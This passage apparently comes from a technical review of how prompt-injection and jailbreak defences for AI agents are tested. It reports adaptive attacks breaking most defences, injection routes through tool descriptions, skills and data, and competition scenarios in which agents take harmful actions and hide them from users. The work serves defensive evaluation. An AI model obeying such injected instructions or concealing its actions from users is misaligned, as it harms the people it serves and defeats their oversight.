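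- Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites promising attempts from a pool, with up to 800 queries per test case.
- Human attack, through an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to show the model which text to trust | Above 95% (search) |
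| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% (search) |
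| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% (search) |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 94% (search) |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% (search) |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% (reinforcement learning) |
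| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 95% (search) |

The rates are shares of test cases, except for Data Sentinel, where the figure is the hijacked model's accuracy at the attacker's task. The attack got past Data Sentinel every time. The four detectors were protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues also ran the static attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and measured rates as low as 1%. How well the static attacks worked depended heavily on which model the defence was protecting:

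| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, although search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini could therefore have appeared perfect in the static test. A static test should always include the undefended model.

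### What the study supports

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. This is a sound way to refute a claim of robustness but a poor way to rank defences, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable. The 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and the 71% against PIGuard come from different attacks on different benchmarks with different goals. PIGuard also blocked legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

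A defence that can be broken may still make attacks succeed less often. On GPT-5 Mini, search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 75% without it. This difference may be partly luck, because the search gave very different results from run to run and had only one run per case. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made no improvement on an undefended model. Their results for the other three models support this, but the difference on GPT-5 Mini is large enough that the conclusion is too strong for that model.

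The study's query counts give some indication of how much effort it takes to break a defence, although the study was not about that. Where search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries to the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches and the computing that the attacker's own model used.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected text cannot change a finished plan and the attacks would have failed in most of their scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. All twelve defences they tested failed, which is strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist malicious text, but not about designs that restrict what an agent can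 do.

On 29 test cases that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every case, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. A failed automated attack, even an adaptive one, is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a skilled person.

### Designers' responses and newer defences

Two of the attackers had worked on defences in the study. Sitawarin helped design StruQ, and Schulhoff had published Prompt Sandwiching. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues have revised *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) since the attacks appeared. The current version reports a 1.9% success rate on AgentDojo's static attacks and adds adaptive tests with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. That attack differs from the search that reached 96%, so the newer results do not refute the earlier one. Chen and colleagues call their work "an initial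 step" and do not claim to have solved prompt injection.

Several defences from 2026 had adaptive tests from the start. *MINE* is one, but its designers compared it with other defences using the attack they had written for their own filter. On one dataset, this attack succeeded 61% and 80% of the time against two of the other defences, and the designers concluded that *MINE* was the only usable defence under this attack. A fair ranking would need a separate adaptive attack for each defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) comes closer to this, because it trains a new attacker for every version of the model, defended or not.

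The gap between static and adaptive results is sometimes smaller than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model and compared the strongest static attack with the strongest adaptive attack for each. The average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These smaller gaps could be due to either weaker adaptive attacks or better defences.

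Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, studied the kind of defence that Nasr and colleagues had mostly left out. These systems use ordinary code to decide which actions an agent may take, whatever the injected text has persuaded the model to attempt. They point out that the designers of these systems had also relied mostly on static benchmarks. They tested one such system, Progent, on a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

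The best adaptive attack cannot do worse than the static ones, so the lower figure suggests that this adaptive attack was weak or that the difference was due to chance. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single template by hand. They say the result is consistent with such defences being harder to attack, but they don't claim to have shown this.

An adaptive attack also needs a scorer that can detect its successes. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid secrets in a model's instructions and ran an attacker that revised its prompts over up to 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed within 277 rounds. A filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, recommend such filters.

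But the filter blocked replies that contained exact text from the instructions, and the scorer also counted leaks by looking for exact text. A reply that leaked a secret in encoded form could have passed the filter, and the scorer would have missed it. A score of zero was therefore almost guaranteed, however well the filter worked. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss paraphrased and encoded leaks.

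### How an interface prevents adaptation

The *JailbreakBench* harness allows adaptive attacks, but its published scores come from static ones. To test defences, Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on undefended models and replayed them on the defended versions. One defence, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, stopped only the attack that produces garbled strings. An attacker who knew about that defence would write fluent prompts instead. Chao and colleagues say that replaying prompts is possibly the simplest type of evaluation and gives only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate.

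They left the design of attacks open because they expected the best attack to differ from one defence to another, and they accept adaptive attacks as submissions. Adaptive attacks are therefore in H, the set that the harness can run, but they enter R, the set that testers actually run, only if somebody writes them. A reader who sees a low score on the leaderboard needs to know whether anyone has tried to write an adaptive attack against the defence.

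Fixed prompts can still show that a defence fails. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and ran them against six defences without adapting them. A filter designed to reject unusual text caught none of them in 3,000 trials, and a monitor meant to stop harmful conversations missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. Designers had built most of these defences to stop garbled strings, but the prompts were fluent. A fixed set from a different source can therefore expose an assumption that the defence shared with its original test.

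In some harnesses, attackers can write new attacks but are not told what they are attacking. Participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran did not know which defences were in place, or whether there were any. Against the MELON defence, search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

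The success of an attack search also depends on the feedback it gets. If the harness reports only success or failure, near misses look the same as hopeless attempts, and Nasr and colleagues say that the search becomes little better than random. They therefore gave their search the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate model. Kurakin and colleagues tested one kind of feedback, the target's written reasoning. Letting their attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read it raised the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries from 0% to 8%.

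There is a good reason to withhold some feedback. *JailbreakBench* bars submissions from using its official judge so that nobody can tune an attack to the judge's mistakes. An attacker can still get most of the useful feedback by using another judge during the search, but a harness that returns no feedback prevents the search.

The last restriction is that a harness that tests a filter and the model behind it separately cannot search for inputs that defeat both. Suppose that the filter misses 5% of the attacks on one list, and that the model obeys 5% of the attacks on another. Multiplying these rates to estimate that 0.25% of attacks would succeed assumes that the two failures are independent and that the attacker picks attacks at random. A real attacker needs only one input that defeats both, and can search for it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filter's verdict and confidence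 score along with the model's behaviour, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro behind PromptGuard in 94% of cases.

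## Tools, documents and other routes into an agent

An attacker can usually reach a chatbot only through the message box. An agent also reads emails, web pages, files and the output of every tool it calls, and strangers write much of that text. A test harness that accepts only a user prompt cannot deliver attacks through these other sources.

### How text reaches an agent

Before an agent starts a task, its software gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. The model picks a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often many times. Some agents also load "skills" (saved instructions for one kind of work), keep a memory between tasks or exchange messages with other agents. An attacker can try to plant instructions in any of this text.

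| Route | What the attacker must control | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, email or file | Something the agent will open | During the task |
| Tool result | The tool, or data that it returns | After calling the tool |
| Tool description | The tool's documentation | Before choosing a tool |
| Skill | The saved instructions | When it loads the skill |
| Memory | Something the agent stored earlier | In a later task |
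| Another agent | That agent, or what it reads | Whenever the two communicate |

Anyone can send an agent an email, but only a tool's supplier, or someone who has tampered with the tool, can change its description. A threat model therefore has to specify which routes the attacker controls. If a test harness lacks one of those routes, it cannot run any attack that depends on that route.

Testers with a chat-only harness could paste a malicious web page into the user's message, but this would distort the attack. The model would receive the page as if the user had written it and would have no tools to carry out the harmful action.

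### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a harness for prompt injection that other researchers now use widely. A test case has six steps:

1. AgentDojo sets up one of four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency or a bank. Each has invented data and tools that can read or change it.
2. The agent receives a user task, such as paying a bill described in a file.
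3. The attacker has an injection task, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
4. Parts of the data, such as the body of an email, contain placeholders. AgentDojo works out which of these the agent should come across while doing the user task, and the attack supplies text for each one.
5. The agent calls tools until it finishes.
6. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. Both can compare the environment before and after.

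Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gave 629 test cases. There are now more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Debenedetti and colleagues check the environment's state instead of using a language model as judge, because the judge would have to read the injected text and might follow it too. They also measure how many user tasks the agent completes, since an incompetent agent will also fail at the attacker's task. Attacks on Command R+, a model from 2024, succeeded in only 0.95% of test cases, but the model completed just 25% of user tasks when nobody was attacking it. AgentDojo can also give the agent the injection task as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

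### What the supplied attacks miss

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted AgentDojo to keep changing, and expected other researchers to add tasks, defences and especially adaptive attacks. To add an attack, a researcher writes a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for the placeholders.

The supplied attacks are general templates, and their wording strongly affects how often they succeed. On GPT-4o, three templates succeeded in 4% to 6% of test cases, while a fourth, which addressed the model and the user by name, succeeded in about 48%. Getting either name wrong cut the fourth template's success rate to about half that of a version with no names. A tester who ran only the three weaker templates would have thought GPT-4o fairly robust.

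In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared existing attacks with ones tailored to a specific model and reported the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date but was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks that they had held back.

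The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they did not depend on details of the workspace. AgentDojo's interface had always allowed such attacks, but testers who ran only the supplied attacks had missed them.

CAISI also tried attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, whereas AgentDojo normally allows one attempt. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, and would have risen more if all the cases had been equally easy to break. The average also doesn't show that the tasks differed greatly in seriousness, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

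A harness limits the attacker's goals as well as the attacker's text. AgentDojo had no tests for running a malicious program, stealing data in bulk or sending personalised phishing emails, so CAISI added tasks for these, and the agent often carried them out. Until then, a low AgentDojo score gave no direct evidence of whether an injection could make the agent run a malicious program.

The original AgentDojo also excluded some attacks that testers might want to write. It did not support agents that read images. Attackers could not influence where the injected text appeared in a tool's output, although text near the end worked best. AgentDojo also reset the agent's context after every task, which ruled out injections telling the agent to wait until its user asked for something that required more powerful tools.

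### The same text through two routes

AgentDojo's standard attacks arrive in the data that tools return. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, extended it to compare this route with tool descriptions. They gave the agent a tool that the attacker controlled and put exactly the same text either in its output or in its description. The tasks, the other tools and the scoring stayed the same. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the four environments, for four of the 13 models:

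| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool output, while GPT-4.1 did far worse. But when the same text was in the tool description, GPT-4.1 was safer than GPT-5.4. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two routes. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one route barely predicted its rank on the other.

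Sakib and colleagues do not explain why the models differ. One possible factor is that the agent always sees a tool's description but its output only after calling the tool.

Testing only tool output was not badly misleading for most models. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate through tool output with the higher of its rates through the two routes tested. The median difference was 1.4 percentage points. The mean was 9.1, largely because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the only two models with rates below 10% through tool output. The standard test was therefore most misleading about the models that looked safest. The study used one main type of attack text and two routes, and other text or routes could give different results.

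The measured effect of defences also depended on the route. In a smaller test with three models in the banking environment, Prompt Sandwiching reduced the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with the defence and 51.1% without it. Spotlighting made little difference on either route. A filter that removed tools the task did not seem to need stopped every attack on both routes, but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

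### Attacks that the user does not notice

A successful attack is more dangerous if the agent's reply gives no sign of it. If the agent pays a stranger but its reply reads like a normal summary, the user has no reason to call the bank. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) made concealment a condition of success in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan.

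The competition had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. Each participant saw a prepared conversation with one gap, for example in the body of an email, and knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. After the participant filled the gap, the agent had one turn, in which it could call several tools.

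In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The injected text is an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a summary that looks ordinary and misses the deadline.

Dziemian and colleagues scored most attacks in two stages. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the final reply hid both the injection and the action. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

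Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its reply also passed the check for keeping the attack hidden, which gives the published 8.5%. Checking only the action would have given a rate of about 16%, without separating attacks a user might notice from hidden ones. The hidden share of harmful actions also varied between models, at 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

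AgentDojo could include a similar condition, because its scoring function already receives the agent's final reply. But deciding whether a reply is misleading would probably require a language model as judge, which Debenedetti and colleagues tried to avoid.

The published rates per attempt also understate how vulnerable the agents were to a persistent attacker. Participants succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%). They succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

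The success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues are not a true upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The researchers call them one because real attackers would know less than the participants did about the conversation and the agent's tools. But the participants varied in skill and chose how much effort to spend on each model, and more skilled attackers with the same information could have succeeded more often.

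The ranking changed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed about 2,700 of the successful attacks on every model that could accept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest model in the live competition, but the stored attacks succeeded more often on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%). Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus.

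The team released the software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. A tester who ran only those attacks on the same closed models would probably measure a success rate close to zero.

### An earlier competition and a larger simulation

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. They could attack by talking to the agent directly or by planting text in outside data, and they did not have to hide the result from a user.

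More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's main success rate is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Comparing that figure with the 0.5% to 8.5% from 2026 would exaggerate any improvement. The models, scenarios and conditions for success also changed between the competitions.

Comparisons within the 2025 competition are more useful. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own attacks and targets, so the route may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a harness with only a chat box could not have run the indirect attacks, which succeeded more often.

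*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human attackers with an automated one and built more than 50 simulated services, including versions of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The attacker can write the user's prompt, alter tool descriptions and skills, plant text in the services, or combine these. In one example, the attacker uses an email to add an instruction to the user's to-do list to change an emergency contact, and a Slack message to add another to send money to that contact. Each instruction looks harmless alone. The attacker then uses a calendar note to get the agent to work through the list.

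The platform's benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, each with a program that checks the final state of the services. Success rates varied by route, as these results for two agents show:

| Route | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 31.7% | 48.2% |
| Tool description | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skill | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Data in the services | 19.7% | 26.7% |
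| Data and tool description together | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Data in the services, the route closest to AgentDojo's, had the lowest rate for both agents. But the attacks on different routes had different text and goals, so this is weaker evidence about the routes than the experiment by Sakib and colleagues. The skill figures could also come from as few as 18 test cases. The results don't include separate figures for memory or for messages from other agents.

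Chen, Liu and colleagues also conclude that the software around a model strongly affects its security. With GPT-5.2, indirect attacks succeeded on 46.7% of tasks under OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% under OpenClaw, an open-source alternative. However, the attacker had developed its attacks against OpenAI's software running GPT-5.1, and the benchmark replayed the successful ones on the other systems. Some may have failed on OpenClaw because they were designed for different software.

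This replay also complicates the ranking of the agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust, and it had the lowest rate for direct attacks, at 26.9%. For indirect attacks, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had a lower rate than Claude Code, at 17.7% compared with 25.2%. Both agents may do worse against attacks developed specifically for them.

### What developers report

Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, now separate prompt injection results by route and number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%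 without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a vulnerability that the coding result alone would not have revealed.

Anthropic has also reported separate tests with adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and web browsing, and its card for Claude Opus 5 describes improvements over Opus 4.8 on all three. It has also reported attacks by outside testers and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find successful attacks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for these models again has a section on prompt injection.

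Some of the figures are still easy to misread. In its summary of the card for Claude Fable 5, the company Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It does not specify whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, attacks could have succeeded once each in as many as 82% of scenarios, since one success in 200 attempts is 0.5%. If it is a share of scenarios, attacks succeeded in almost none of them.

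In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The benchmark's name suggests that it was built from Gray Swan's 2026 competition, in which case it replays stored attacks. Gray Swan had also given developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to help them improve robustness. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a good result against an attacker who can adapt.

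In early 2026, a VentureBeat headline singled out Anthropic for publishing such numbers. OpenAI and Google have since released several newer models, so this comparison may be out of date. Kurakin and colleagues do report the number of attempts in their adaptive tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but they tested the model without its external defences rather than the finished product.

### The cost of more realistic tests

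Adding routes, attempts and adaptive attackers makes a test more expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running all 629 AgentDojo cases once on GPT-4o cost about $35. At that price, running every case 200 times through each of five routes would cost $35,000 for one model, not counting the computation an adaptive attacker needs. Chen, Liu and colleagues spent about 16,000 hours of expert time over 20 months on their platform and benchmark, plus $120,000 in model usage fees. The two competitions offered prizes of about $172,000 and $40,000.

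More realistic tests are also harder to repeat. A competition's result depends on who enters and which models they choose to attack. In the 2026 competition, one model was added late, another was unavailable for a while, and three were excluded from the computer-use scenarios because they do not accept images. Some of the simulated tools used a language model to write their output, which can vary from run to run. Even stored attacks did not always work again on the model they had originally broken.

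Scoring becomes less certain too. A program can reliably check whether money left an account, but it must recognise every way the agent could have achieved the attacker's goal. CAISI found and fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, and a larger platform has more tasks that could contain such bugs. A judge that scores concealment adds its own errors. Dziemian and colleagues based their pass mark of 7 out of 10 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

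The DecodingTrust-Agent platform solves part of the problem by resetting every simulated service to a saved state, which makes fixed attacks easier to reproduce. Adaptive attackers will still write different text for different agents. Testers with less money can extend a harness they already have. For example, Sakib and colleagues found large differences between models by moving one piece of text from a tool's output to its description, without building a new environment.

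## The case for standard tests, and signs that one is too narrow

Testers impose many of these restrictions on purpose. They argue that robustness results should be comparable, repeatable, cheap to produce and safe to publish. Results from an attack written for one defence have none of these properties by default, so they think tests should run through a fixed interface.

### What a fixed interface provides

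Comparability matters because small choices can change a result a lot. Beyer and colleagues ran the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template that formats the conversation, the filter on allowed tokens and the model's numerical precision. Leaving out the system message (the developer's standing instructions) cut the success rate from 77% to 47%. If two teams choose their own settings, a 14-point difference between the results for their defences may come from the settings alone.

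Tailored attacks also take a lot of expert time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-examined one conference's defences in 2018 spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them. With a fixed interface, designers connect their own defence once, and every attack in the package can then run on it. Saving money on tests can still create work for other people. Beyer and colleagues note that some teams save money by testing on as few as 40 prompts from a larger set. Anyone who wants a fair comparison must then rerun the earlier methods on the same prompts.

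Whether a test can be repeated depends more on researchers' habits than on the kind of attack, since anyone can rerun a tailored attack if its designers release working code. Human attackers are an exception, because a competition can't be repeated exactly once its participants have learned from it.

Publishing a test safely can make it harder to repeat. Maple and colleagues publish success rates by category of attack but withhold the prompts, templates and code, which only authorised auditors and trusted researchers may see. This keeps working jailbreaks out of circulation but also stops most readers from repeating the test. By contrast, *Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms written by AI agents, comes with all of its attacks, on the grounds that secrecy only helps attackers who would find them anyway.

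These are good reasons to have a fixed test, but they do not show that a fixed test is enough. A test can be cheap, repeatable and safe to publish, and give comparable scores, without finding the vulnerabilities that exist. For example, a program that gave every system a score of 50% would have all four properties but find no vulnerabilities.

### RobustML and RobustBench

The RobustML site tried to do without a fixed test. It listed published image defences with their code, threat models and claimed results, but ran no attacks of its own and instead had a column for analyses by outside researchers. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues recommended it for keeping track of which defences had failed, but observed that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only about one re-evaluated earlier ones. By 2021 Croce and colleagues judged that outside evaluations were too rare for RobustML to give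 a full picture of the field. If a defence had no analysis beside it, readers could not tell whether it had survived an attack or nobody had tried one.

RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on every model, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy from AutoAttack or any other evaluation. Outsiders can submit stronger results through a standard form. The maintainers add their own adaptive attacks when the Square Attack flag indicates a possible problem, and they have said they will replace AutoAttack if a better package appears that needs no tuning and takes about as much compute.

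Every entry therefore has at least one result that does not come from its designers, which RobustML could not guarantee. The second column has also changed the ranking, since MeanSparse would be first on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard if only AutoAttack counted. But that column still depends largely on volunteers. When the two columns show the same figure, a tailored attack may have failed or may never have been tried.

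Standard targets can cause a similar problem for attacks. Before RobustBench, researchers usually tried new attacks on the same two defended models for each dataset, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to those models. They released more than 80 models partly to give attack designers a wider choice.

### Four warning signs

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists checks that can expose a faulty test of an image classifier. Many rely on relationships that must hold for the best possible attacks, so if the measured results break one, the search for attacks was too weak.

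One sign that a test is too narrow is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Extra access cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the white-box search must have missed a stronger one, often because of gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack works. The check fails if a defence hinders both kinds of attack. In 2019, randomised models were the most common kind to defeat gradient-free attacks. The sign is also less informative for language models, because text-only attacks often beat gradient searches whatever the defence.

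Another sign is that an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. Such an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, so success should reach 100%. Under the l-infinity norm, a limit of 0.5 is enough for a similar check. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this limit lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give that grey image a single label, which is correct for only a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set. If a test reports more than 10% robust accuracy at this limit, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. An attack can pass this check and still search badly at the smaller limit of 8/255.

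Raising the perturbation limit should never lower the success rate, and an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Extra steps should eventually stop helping, and Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that they have. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally settled within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks often needed over 100,000 queries. Some defences took a million gradient steps to test properly. A success rate that never rises after the first step is suspicious. One that rises and then levels off suggests that the search has finished, but the search could also be stuck, so levelling off does not prove that no better attack exists. With repeated attempts on a language model, a flat success rate can be accurate if some requests always succeed and the rest never do.

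One sign that a jailbreak test is too narrow is that altered prompts succeed less often than plain ones, as happened with three systems in the MLCommons benchmark. An attacker can always send the plain request, so the attacks in the test cannot be the best available. Maple and colleagues recommend examining robustness together with capability, because a system may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, and a system that does nothing is trivially safe. If altered prompts succeed more often than plain ones, the attacks are of some use, but much stronger ones may exist.

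None of these signs can reveal an attack that the interface excludes, because each compares results from attacks that the harness ran. For example, a single-prompt harness would miss a model's failures if they occur only in long conversations. To find such gaps, testers have to compare the interface with the threat model or run an attack outside the harness.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expected some useless defences to pass every check, and noted that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

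### AttackBench

The warning signs can show that an attack is weak, but not how weak. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured this by ranking attacks. It ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, some with defences and some without. Each attack could use up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, and AttackBench kept the best adversarial image found during the run.

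The ranking compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, AttackBench records the smallest perturbation with which each attack fooled the model. It then plots robust accuracy against the perturbation limit, once for each attack and once for an imaginary combined attack that uses the smallest perturbation found for each image. An attack's optimality on one model is

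(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the combined attack breaks every image, and A and A* are the areas under the single attack's curve and the combined attack's curve between 0 and ε₀. If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A is 4.5 and A* is 3, the optimality is (9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3), or 75%. An attack that matches the combined attack on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over the models.

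The table gives some results for CIFAR-10. The l-1 norm is the sum of all the changes to an image.

| Attack | Norm | Success with unlimited perturbation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD, original code | l-infinity | 100% | 97.6% |
| FGSM (one step) | l-infinity | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| Auto-PGD, original code | l-1 | 100% | 90.9% |
| PGD, Foolbox library | l-1 | 100% | 55.6% |
| Auto-PGD, ART library | l-1 | 98.8% | 25.6% |

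The Foolbox version of PGD passes the unlimited-perturbation check perfectly, but its optimality is only 55.6%. No attack reached 100% optimality, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks.

Auto-PGD's scores varied widely between implementations. Cinà and colleagues traced the ART library's low score to its default of five random starts, compared with one in the original code. The extra starts used up the allowed number of passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. The low score therefore partly reflects AttackBench's limit on passes, and the same code might do well in a test with a fixed perturbation limit and more computing. On ImageNet, with the l-infinity norm, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. The two versions used different losses by default. In a shorter account, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor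 and colleagues (2025) advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it.

Optimality measures closeness to the best known attack, which may be far from the best possible one. If a defence masks gradients so well that all 102 implementations need perturbations twice as large as necessary, some could still score 100%. AttackBench also leaves out gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack. It can therefore help testers reduce V(H) − V(R), the vulnerability that a weak search misses, but it gives no information about V(T) − V(H), the vulnerability that the interface hides.

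### Automating adaptive attacks

If software could design a new attack for each defence, a test might be both standard and adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". The tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automated part of this work by searching combinations of known techniques for the one that worked best against a given defence. It partly rediscovered or even improved on some handmade attacks. The paper describes the tool's search space as "inherently incomplete" and predicts that experts will keep inventing new kinds of attack.

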